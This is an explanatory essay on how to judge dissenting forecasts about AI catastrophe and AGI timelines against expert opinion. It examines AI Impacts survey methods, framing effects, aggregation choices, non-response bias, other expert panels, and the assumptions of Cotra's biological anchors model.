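# Judging dissenting forecasts about advanced AI against expert opinion

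## What counts as a dissenting forecast, and three ways to check one

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about where it will lead in the long run. Their published estimates of the chance that it will destroy humanity range from well under 1% to near certainty. A forecast is dissenting when it is far, in either direction, from the typical answer of a stated group of experts at a stated date. Both someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand dissent from most surveyed researchers.

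Whether a forecast counts as dissent depends on when it was made and how widely expert estimates varied. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports surveys of AI researchers on the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power. The median (middle) estimate was 5% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024, so a person who said 10% throughout was a mild dissenter in the first survey and typical in the second. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a commentary on the later survey, puts the middle half of the answers between 1% and 25%, so a forecast of 20% hardly counts as dissent.

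An outsider has good reason to start out sceptical of dissenters. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Contrarian Excuses* that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones, and that neutral outsiders should give most of them a lower probability, though perhaps one high enough to justify a closer look. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it works best where the majority has studied the question, and it may not have studied a new one. Hanson acknowledges this in *Prefer Contrarian Questions*, where he argues that academics crowd around recently published topics and topics that show off difficult methods, so an important question can be neglected. He advises dissenting about which questions deserve study, then sticking to standard assumptions and being slow to disagree with others about the answers.

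That advice is hard to follow when nobody has worked out a standard answer. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in his 2021 essay *AI Timelines* that his claims about advanced AI concerned topics with no field of experts devoted to them. Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive draws on computer science, neuroscience, growth economics, probability theory and history, and no job or credential covers all of them.

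### A probability for something that can happen only once

Anyone can check a weather service's "30% chance of rain" by collecting all the days on which it gave that figure and counting the wet ones. The match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration. Nobody can do this for the arrival of human-level AI. It's a one-time event that has not occurred, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out, so no forecaster has a record on it. (Theirs is a report from the research organisation RAND. By its own account, language models wrote most of the prose and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

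A probability for such an event expresses a degree of belief. Someone who says 10% is about as confident that the event will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball, without looking, from a bag of ten. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both remarks. They are consistent if the 10% describes his uncertainty rather than a measurement. The reasons behind such a number are therefore more informative than the number itself.

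The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p / (1 − p). A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, 50% is even odds, and 95% is 19 to 1. Odds are useful because evidence multiplies them. Suppose some finding is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Odds of 1 to 9 then become 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31%.

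This changes how extreme a forecast looks. Measured from a median of 10%, a forecast of 50% is forty percentage points away and a forecast of 0.5% less than ten, so the alarmed forecaster seems the wilder of the two. In odds, the 50% forecast is higher than the median by a factor of 9 and the 0.5% forecast is lower by a factor of about 22. The reassuring forecaster has moved further, and needs stronger evidence or a different starting point to justify it. (A forecast of 95% is higher by a factor of 171, which is a lot to ask of any argument.)

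A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the chance of A given that B is true. Many quoted forecasts are conditional, and people tend to leave out the condition when they repeat them. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several personal estimates of the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

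To turn a conditional figure into an overall one, a forecaster has to say how likely the condition is and what happens if it fails:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Suppose someone puts the risk at 70% without regulation or a slowdown and 10% with either, and thinks the two situations are equally likely (the 10% and the equal odds are invented for illustration). Their overall estimate is 0.35 + 0.05, or 40%, so quoting it as 70% would be a serious misreading.

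The event being forecast can also shift. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) sets out the survey question behind the 10% median, which covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and sets no deadline. Hubinger's figure is for extinction alone, within ten years. His forecast is a good deal more alarming, even though the numbers are nearly identical, because he gives at least as high a chance to a narrower event in a shorter time.

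### When AI arrives, and what happens afterwards

Some forecasts are about when AI will reach a given level of ability, and others are about what happens after that. The first kind often concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work, though Sarma and colleagues list eight competing definitions. They also separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one: a capability first exists, then businesses and the public use it, then it measurably changes the economy or national security. Factories in the United States adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Such long delays may not apply to software, which spreads much faster. ChatGPT,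 for example, reached 100 million users within two months.

The chance of an AI catastrophe is the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Two forecasters could therefore both put the chance of catastrophe this century at 4.5% while disagreeing about each part. One thinks AGI is 90% likely by 2100 and catastrophe 5% likely if it comes. The other thinks AGI is only 15% likely, but catastrophe 30% likely if it comes. If a new AI system were startlingly capable, the second forecaster would have to raise the total sharply, while the first would hardly change theirs because they already expected AGI.

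### Three groups called experts

"Expert" covers at least three groups of people in this dispute. AI researchers build the systems or publish on the methods. Superforecasters have an excellent record on short-range forecasting questions, mostly geopolitical ones. A smaller and looser group studies the long-term effects advanced AI would have on the world.

A forecast can agree with one group and dissent from another. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a March 2025 review by 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts from several groups. In 2023, published AI researchers typically gave a 25% chance that AI would outdo people at every task by about 2032. In 2022, a panel of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2047. A forecast of 25% by 2032 would therefore agree with the typical researcher but dissent from the superforecasters.

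Part of that fifteen-year gap comes from differences in definition and timing rather than in who answered. The superforecasters used a different definition, which included robotic skills, and they answered before the release of ChatGPT led many people to bring their dates forward. The researchers' forecasts have moved earlier again since then. Portfolio reports that in December 2024 the typical respondent expected an even chance by 2042 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply, compared with 2047 a year earlier.

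It is also unclear which group should set the standard. AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but lack that technical knowledge. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise over the other. Karnofsky compares asking AI researchers when transformative AI will arrive to asking solar energy companies to forecast climate change, since both have some relevant knowledge but building a technology is different from forecasting.

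People who study long-term effects have at least read the arguments. *Is my view contrarian?*, an essay whose author thinks the long-run impact of AGI will probably be extremely bad, calls them "scholastic experts", who know the material but haven't shown that they predict better than anyone else. It also compares them to specialists in arguments about God's existence. Most of those specialists believe in God, but nearly all of them did before they encountered the arguments, so their agreement is weak evidence. Similarly, people may choose to study AI because they already worry about it. One reader objected that the comparison fails because nobody raises a five-year-old to believe in dangerous AI, and a person has to encounter the arguments to form the view at all. Another replied that films such as *The Terminator* had already instilled the belief. The exchange doesn't settle whether belief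 came before study or after it, but that is the right question to ask, because the answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute.

A dissenter therefore has many ways to choose a group of experts who agree with them. Hanson notes that one can usually define the "valid" critics of a view so that its supporters outnumber them. The obvious safeguard is to name the group before looking at its answer.

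### Splitting the question, inviting objections, tracing the claims

Judging whether a particular dissenter has thought carefully requires examining the forecast itself, not just counting how many experts agree with it. Three checks are useful for this.

Decomposition means splitting a forecast into smaller questions whose answers combine into the whole. Suppose a traveller feels about 80% sure of catching a connecting flight. The first plane has an 80% chance of landing on time. If it does, there's a 70% chance that the passport queue is short, and if both go well, a 90% chance that the gate is still open. Multiplying these gives about a 50% chance of catching the flight. Decomposition has shown that the traveller was overconfident and that the passport queue is the biggest risk.

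The structure can mislead as well. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps went well, or the forecast will count the same bad luck twice. The list may also leave out other routes to the same result, which makes the total too low. For example, a traveller whose first plane is late can still make the connection if the second plane is late too. Multiplying many probabilities also gives a low total on any subject, since six steps at 80% each come to about 26%. Decomposition shows how a forecast reaches its answer, but the list of steps may still be wrong.

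In iterated criticism, outsiders repeatedly object and the author answers or revises. Suppose a walker posts a plan for a week in the hills. One reader replies that the bridge on the third day's route is gone, so the walker reroutes, and another reader notices that the new path has no water. After a few rounds the objections get smaller, which is mildly reassuring. Karnofsky describes doing something similar with AI. He and his colleagues first discussed their ideas with AI researchers and economists, but found that they couldn't state the case concretely enough for anyone to refute it. So they wrote technical reports and commissioned reviews from outside experts, some of whom disagreed on significant points.

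This process can't produce objections that nobody involved has thought of, or objections from critics who find the whole subject too silly to bother with. Karnofsky concedes the second possibility. Hanson adds that advocates have more patience for their own case than critics do, so they can keep adding detail and then complain that the critics haven't read it. A long list of answered objections is worth little if the author chose the objectors, or if answering them never changed the forecast.

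Claim checking means tracing individual statements, figures, equations or code back to their evidence. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a group of outsiders checked Karnofsky's essay this way. They compared his probabilities with the technical reports behind them, found them reasonable on that basis, and judged that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports. This is good evidence that he summarised his sources fairly, but it doesn't show that the sources are right.

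The RAND report defines one survey term in two ways, even though human reviewers caught the language models inventing papers and misattributing quotations, and each coauthor then went through every reference. Its summary correctly describes high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in the AI researcher surveys, as machines outperforming people at every task. A later chapter, discussing the same survey, uses a much easier standard from an older survey by other researchers, machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The chapter then compares HLMI with the automation of all labour and reports a gap of 69 years between the two dates. That gap looks natural under the easier definition but is rather puzzling under the correct one, because an occupation is made up of tasks. The mistake doesn't undermine the report's broader point that survey answers depend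 on definitions.

The three checks are better at finding bad work than at confirming that a forecast is right. A forecast can pass all three and still turn out wrong if its author, critics and sources share a false assumption.

### The inside view and the outside view

Decomposition and claim checking mostly examine reasoning from the details of the case, which psychologists call the inside view. Taking the outside view means setting those details aside and looking at how similar cases turned out. *Inside vs. outside view* explains the difference with an example that goes back to Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo in 1993. To predict how long a team will take to design a school curriculum, a forecaster can study the team and its plan, or find out how long past teams took to design similar ones. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the second method as relying on how comparable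 projects performed, and *The outside view* recommends starting from that record and adjusting cautiously for whatever is unusual about the case.

This works well for curricula and construction projects, but with AI it is hard to choose the right comparison. Advanced AI looks fairly safe when compared with past technologies that people feared would end the world, but dangerous when compared with encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one. A third comparison, with earlier predictions about AI, gives reason to distrust everyone's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 such predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from forecasts that had already failed.

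Karnofsky's essay contains both kinds of reasoning about one event, the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. One report he cites uses hardly any detail, only how many years people have been trying, how much they have invested, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. Its central estimate is a 20% chance by 2100. Another works from the likely cost of training a model as big as a human brain, and he reads it as implying about 80% by the same year. These are odds of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, a sixteenfold difference. His own estimate was about two in three, much closer to the detailed model's than to the sparse one's.

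## What surveys of AI researchers measure

People who call a forecast about AI out of line with expert opinion usually have one series of surveys in mind. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran these surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and Katja Grace led every round. The latest round gives an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task by 2042, and a median probability of 10% for extinction or a comparably bad outcome. AI Impacts had to decide whom to ask, how to word each question and how to combine thousands of different answers, and some of those decisions change the result by more than many dissenting forecasts differ from it.

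### The people and the questions

AI Impacts invites researchers to its surveys because they have published, not because they are known for forecasting well. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it widened the list to six venues. The 2022 survey drew 738 replies, or 17% of those invited, and the 2023 survey drew 2,778, or 15%. Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, or 10%, for December 2024. AI Impacts then removed the replies of people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

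The team published those results only in September 2026, when the answers were about 21 months old. It also warns that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. The survey is therefore a poor measure of what the people building the most advanced systems think.

Respondents who forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are told that it arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They should "think feasibility, not adoption", so a researcher who expects such machines in 2042 and their widespread use in 2070 should answer 2042. They must also assume that science continues without major disruption, so a dissenter who gives a late date because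 they expect a war or a worldwide ban on AI research may not disagree with the researchers.

AI Impacts uses three versions of its question about catastrophe and gives each respondent one at random. In the general version, respondents estimate the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline. The hundred-year version adds that time limit. The loss-of-control version covers the same outcome when it results from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

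Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, 51% of respondents asked about loss of control gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with 47% of those asked about AI destroying humanity in any way. Different people answered each question, and chance could explain a gap that small, but there is no sign that respondents allowed for the other ways.

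Respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run results of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst result was 5%, the same as for the general version that year, but the mean was 9% rather than 16.2%. If anything, the mean should have been higher, because respondents had to assume here that HLMI would arrive. Perhaps it was lower because the five probabilities had to add up to 100%.

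The rise in the median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024 reflects a small change in answers. Across the three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one popular answer to the next when few opinions have changed. Here it jumped to 10% because the share giving at least that figure passed one half. The mean for the general version rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

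Answers also varied widely around both medians. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculates from the 2023 data that the middle 90% of answers to the general version ranged from 0% to 70%.

An answer of 5% or 10% also doesn't mean that a researcher is gloomy about AI or worries much about extinction. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. More than half of the respondents to a separate question attributed other people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research. Portfolio also mentions a different survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This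 is compatible with the 10% answer, because someone can think a disaster has a one in ten chance and still worry more about misinformation, which 83% of the December 2024 respondents considered a substantial or extreme concern.

A few other survey questions cover the steps between powerful machines and disaster, and the answers help show where a dissenter disagrees with the majority. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty years. Of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. So someone who is nearly certain that HLMI would bring disaster within a year or two disagrees with the typical researcher about how fast machines would improve, and probably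 about whether they would seek power.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. AI Impacts tests for this effect whenever it asks respondents to forecast a date. It gives half of them a set of probabilities and asks how many years it will take for the event to become that likely, and it gives the other half a set of years and asks how likely the event is by each.

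Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out the raw 2023 answers. These are the medians for HLMI:

| Given a probability, respondents named a time | Given a time, respondents named a probability |
|---|---|
| 10%: 5 years | 10 years: 10% |
| 50%: 20 years | 20 years: 30% |
| 90%: 50 years | 40 years: 50% |

The two halves were random samples of the same profession, so their answers should roughly agree. But researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 20 years (2043), while those asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%. The second group reached 50% only at 40 years (2063).

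The fixed-years wording also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The published figure for 2023, an even chance by 2047, combines the answers to both wordings. This is a reasonable compromise, since neither wording is obviously the right one, but 2047 isn't a date that the typical respondent gave. A plausible explanation for the gap between wordings is that few researchers have worked out a probability curve, so they build an answer around whatever number the question supplies. If so, a forecast ten years from the headline date differs from it by less than the researchers' own answers change when the question is reworded.

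Very small probabilities may be even more sensitive to wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds for some unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, which may make them less susceptible to this effect. If inexperience with rare events were inflating their answers, those who had thought most about AI risk should have given the lowest figures, but they gave higher figures than other respondents. This is some evidence against such inflation, though they may have been more worried about AI to begin with.

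### Every task or every job

AI Impacts puts the date question in a second way as well. Instead of HLMI, some respondents forecast the full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but they are far apart in every round:

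| Round | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The AI Impacts team says it doesn't know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ. It points out that only the HLMI question tells people to assume undisturbed scientific progress. Also, before they forecast FAOL, respondents give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expect to be among the last automated. Picturing a surgeon at work, and then the hardest job they can think of, might well make people answer more cautiously than reading an abstract sentence about "every task". The gap would then be a framing effect, far larger than the effect of asking for years instead of probabilities.

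Another result from 2023 gives some support to the earlier dates. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had progressed towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At the same rate, the remaining progress would take a median of 19 years, which is much closer to the HLMI forecast of 24 years than to the FAOL forecast of 93. But this projection covers research areas separately rather than all at once, and it assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress so far.

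The choice between HLMI and FAOL affects who counts as a dissenter more than any other choice here. A forecast of an even chance by 2040 is two years ahead of the most recent HLMI date and 58 years ahead of the FAOL date from the same survey. The economist who expects full automation in the 2090s also agrees with AI researchers, at least those who were asked about FAOL. Adamczewski finds that the HLMI dates have had far more publicity than the FAOL dates, so people who know the survey only from the news will tend to see late forecasts as more eccentric than they are.

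### How thousands of answers become one curve

Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. To produce a forecast such as "50% by 2047", AI Impacts first fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, showing the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year, and then combines the curves. Adamczewski reran both steps on the 2023 data with different methods.

For the individual curves AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Two adjustable numbers are enough to pass a curve through two points but generally not three, so the fitted curve often misses something the respondent said. AI Impacts picks the curve with the smallest squared error:

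error = Σ (stated probability − fitted probability)²

The survey's curve fitting treats an error of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere, although moving from 94% to 99% is a much larger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which exaggerates the respondent's odds by a factor of 777. He recommends flexible curves that go through all three points exactly. This correction is right in principle, but he reports that it makes only a small difference to the combined result, so the curve fitting is not a good reason to dismiss the survey.

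The method of combining the curves matters much more. AI Impacts takes the arithmetic mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Averaging the years instead doesn't work, because a respondent can name a year arbitrarily far in the future. Among people who named a date for a 90% chance of HLMI, the median was 50 years away and the mean was about 457,000 years away.

Adamczewski uses the median, which conveniently gives the same curve whether it is taken over the probabilities for each year or over the years for each probability. Compared with the mean, the median gives later dates at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones. The mean is higher in the early years because a minority of researchers give the milestone a large probability of arriving very soon. A forecaster who expects HLMI within a few years will therefore look more isolated against the median than against the mean.

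The problem is more serious for FAOL. The probabilities researchers give for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 fall into two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The mean lies between them, so it makes researchers' views look moderate when they are polarised.

Adamczewski's preferred summary, which takes medians and merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. AI Impacts' own curve for HLMI gives 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Both summaries come from the same survey, but their midpoints are 26 years apart. Adamczewski has moderate confidence in merging the two questions and very low confidence in preferring the median. He is much surer that any summary should show how far experts disagree. The middle half of respondents gave answers ranging from a 1% to a 60% chance that machines could do all the tasks or occupations in question by 2048.

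He also considers a method popular among people who study forecasting, the geometric mean of odds. It multiplies the forecasters' odds together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of forecasters:

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 1% and 10%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and the geometric mean of those odds is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead, the combined figure falls to 1.0%. The ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, even though that forecaster's probability is ten times lower.

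That sensitivity is a virtue only if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to. A careless figure drags down the average for the whole group. The method also fails when anyone says 0% or 100%, because a single zero makes the whole product zero, so Adamczewski couldn't use it on the raw forecasts. He tried capping the extreme answers, but the result depended heavily on where he put the cap. The ordinary mean behaved roughly like a geometric mean that treats everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. He thinks that throws away too much, especially since AI Impacts had asked half the respondents about those two probabilities.

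The same problem affects the catastrophe question. Answers to the general version in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, so the geometric mean of odds is undefined, while the median is 5% and the mean 16.2%. In odds, a dissenting forecast of 0.5% is about 10 times lower than the median and 38 times lower than the mean. A critic therefore has to specify which average they are using when they say how far a forecast is from expert opinion.

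### Whether worried researchers skewed the answers

About six in seven of the researchers contacted in 2023 didn't reply, and those who did may have been the ones who already feared AI. This would be non-response bias, which occurs when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. The response rate alone can't rule it out, so other evidence is needed. Among those who answered, 47% put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. If every silent researcher would have put it below 10%, the share for the whole group would be about 7%. If they would all have put it at 10% or more, the share would be about 92%.

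In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long reply to critics of the method, Grace offers several kinds of evidence that the results aren't skewed by who chooses to respond. The invitation describes the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and doesn't mention risk. AI Impacts pays respondents and sends many reminders, so that taking part depends less on enthusiasm. Only about 15% of people who look at the first questions leave without answering, and they can see at most three pages, of which only the last mentions extinction.

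Some critics thought that respondents had skipped the extinction questions or abandoned the survey when they reached them. Grace fully answers this objection. Individual questions have few responses because AI Impacts randomly assigns each one to only part of the sample, and about 95% of the people who answered anything in 2023 reached the end. She also works out the worst case, in which the people who dropped out were the least worried 5% and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the question. The true median would then be the current 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

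Her best evidence against the broader suspicion comes from people with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asks respondents how much they have thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because they fear AI, yet their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents called the topic a particular interest, which limits how many professional AI safety researchers the sample can contain.

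This makes it very hard to maintain that committed worriers produced the 5% median. But the survey offers "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example of "very little" thought. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, that median may be a polite guess by people who don't want to say zero. So the evidence against bias also makes it less likely that the answers draw on much special knowledge. Grace doesn't claim that they do. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and uses them more modestly, to refute the idea that nobody working in AI is worried.

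Researchers might also choose not to reply for reasons unrelated to fear, such as contempt for this kind of forecasting. Grace knows of a few who did, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they could make up about 10% of those who didn't reply, though she doubts it is that many. Demographic differences are easier to measure. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate. Those who did reply expected HLMI sooner and had higher median estimates for extinction or disempowerment, so a fuller response from this group would make the survey's results more alarming.

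Funding could also bias this work, since the funders include Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky helped to run. Grace replies that funding has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone, and that much of it pays respondents to reduce bias. Readers have only her word for the motives, but the questions and anonymised data are public, so critics can check them for slanted wording or analysis.

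These checks cover the 2023 round. The December 2024 round, which is the source of the 10% median that people now quote, had a lower response rate. The worst-case calculation is also less reassuring for that round. Since only 51% of respondents answered 10% or above, it would take only a few unworried people not responding to raise the median from 5% to 10%.

### Panels, repeated rounds and a lecture audience

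*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel (LEAP) of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine predictions, sends the panel questions every month and compares its answers with the public's. Many of the questions concern the next few years, so the institute can eventually score the answers.

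In a survey round in the spring of 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, compared with 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public.

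The superforecasters were not the cautious group on this question, although the 2022 panel had given later dates for AGI than AI researchers did. The question is also far narrower than the one about HLMI, so someone could agree with the experts about long software tasks and still expect machines that do every task to be decades away.

One LEAP question described slower and faster courses of AI progress and asked what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that the "rapid" one best matched reality. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected this after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two figures can be very different. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of panelists to misjudge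 it as rapid, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress almost no chance.

A Delphi study lets experts influence one another more, because they answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one with 272 experts and three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI would each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carries on as usual, but only five would if governments and companies take practical precautions.

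A catastrophe here can mean a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, as much as one bad hurricane can cost, so these results are less alarming than they sound beside a 10% chance of catastrophe with no deadline. A person could agree with this panel on every risk and still think human extinction extremely unlikely. The probabilities also can't be added together, because a single event, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, might count under several of the 24 headings.

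In March 2026 a lecture audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the AI Impacts respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports their answers before and after a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, put counterarguments to him on stage. About 180 people came and 89 completed both polls. Their median answer was about 50% before the talk and about 70% after it, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

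Most of that gap probably has little to do with how well either group understands AI. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Kestin and Soares also told people to assume that AI companies carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so anyone counting on regulation to prevent disaster had to disregard it. And people chose from ranges, such as 40–60%, instead of writing a number. The ranges also exaggerate the effect of the talk, because the median could only move by a whole range. The mean rose by only about six percentage points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer.

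Most of the people who changed their estimates were new to the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. These groups are tiny, but a median that depends so much on who is surveyed, and on what they heard in the previous hour, is weak support for a dissenter's claim to popular backing.

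Polling language models instead is unlikely to solve these problems with human samples. Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 models and got a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. However, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Published polls are probably in their training data, so a model that answers 10% is more likely to be repeating the surveys than confirming them.

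## How reviewers tested the biological anchors timeline model

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the detailed model that Karnofsky read as implying an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. She posted it in 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. Most people call it "biological anchors" because it estimates how much computing advanced AI will need by comparing AI with brains and with evolution. Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews of it, other critics challenged it without being asked, and there are now about six years of data to compare with its assumptions.

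Whether the forecast dissented from expert opinion depends on the survey question. Its central date of 2050 was 11 years earlier than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2016 survey, the latest available at the time, and 86 years earlier than the date for full automation of labor (FAOL).

### From a brain to a date

Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative model", an AI system that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* quotes her more exact test, that the system would raise global economic growth to 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. During training, an AI system learns by making an enormous number of attempts and adjusting itself as it goes. Researchers count the computing this takes in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.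 GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains how Cotra split the question in two: how much computing power training would take with 2020 methods, and when someone could pay for it.

Her answer to the first half starts with the human brain. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains that she took an estimate of its computing power from a report by Joe Carlsmith, a colleague. She then assumed that a transformative model would have to be about ten times as big, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains. In simplified form, her formula for the training is:

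training computing = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person would in one second (three or four words, for someone reading). N is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

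Horizon length is the hardest of these to estimate. A system learning to write one good sentence gets feedback within seconds. If it had to write a whole scientific paper before getting feedback, each example would take far more computation. But a long task may break down into short ones, as an essay does into sentences, and nobody knew how well that would work for the tasks that matter most. Cotra therefore used three ranges: one second to about 17 minutes, 17 minutes to about 12 days, and 12 days to about 32 years.

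She added three estimates that depend more directly on biology. The lifetime anchor is the computing a brain does between birth and the age of 32. The evolution anchor covers all the nervous systems since the first neurons, on the assumption that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gave each anchor a weight:

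| Anchor | Median training computing (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of these far too low | – | 10% |

The second half of the model is about money. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. In the model, all three trends eventually level off, with spending capped at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

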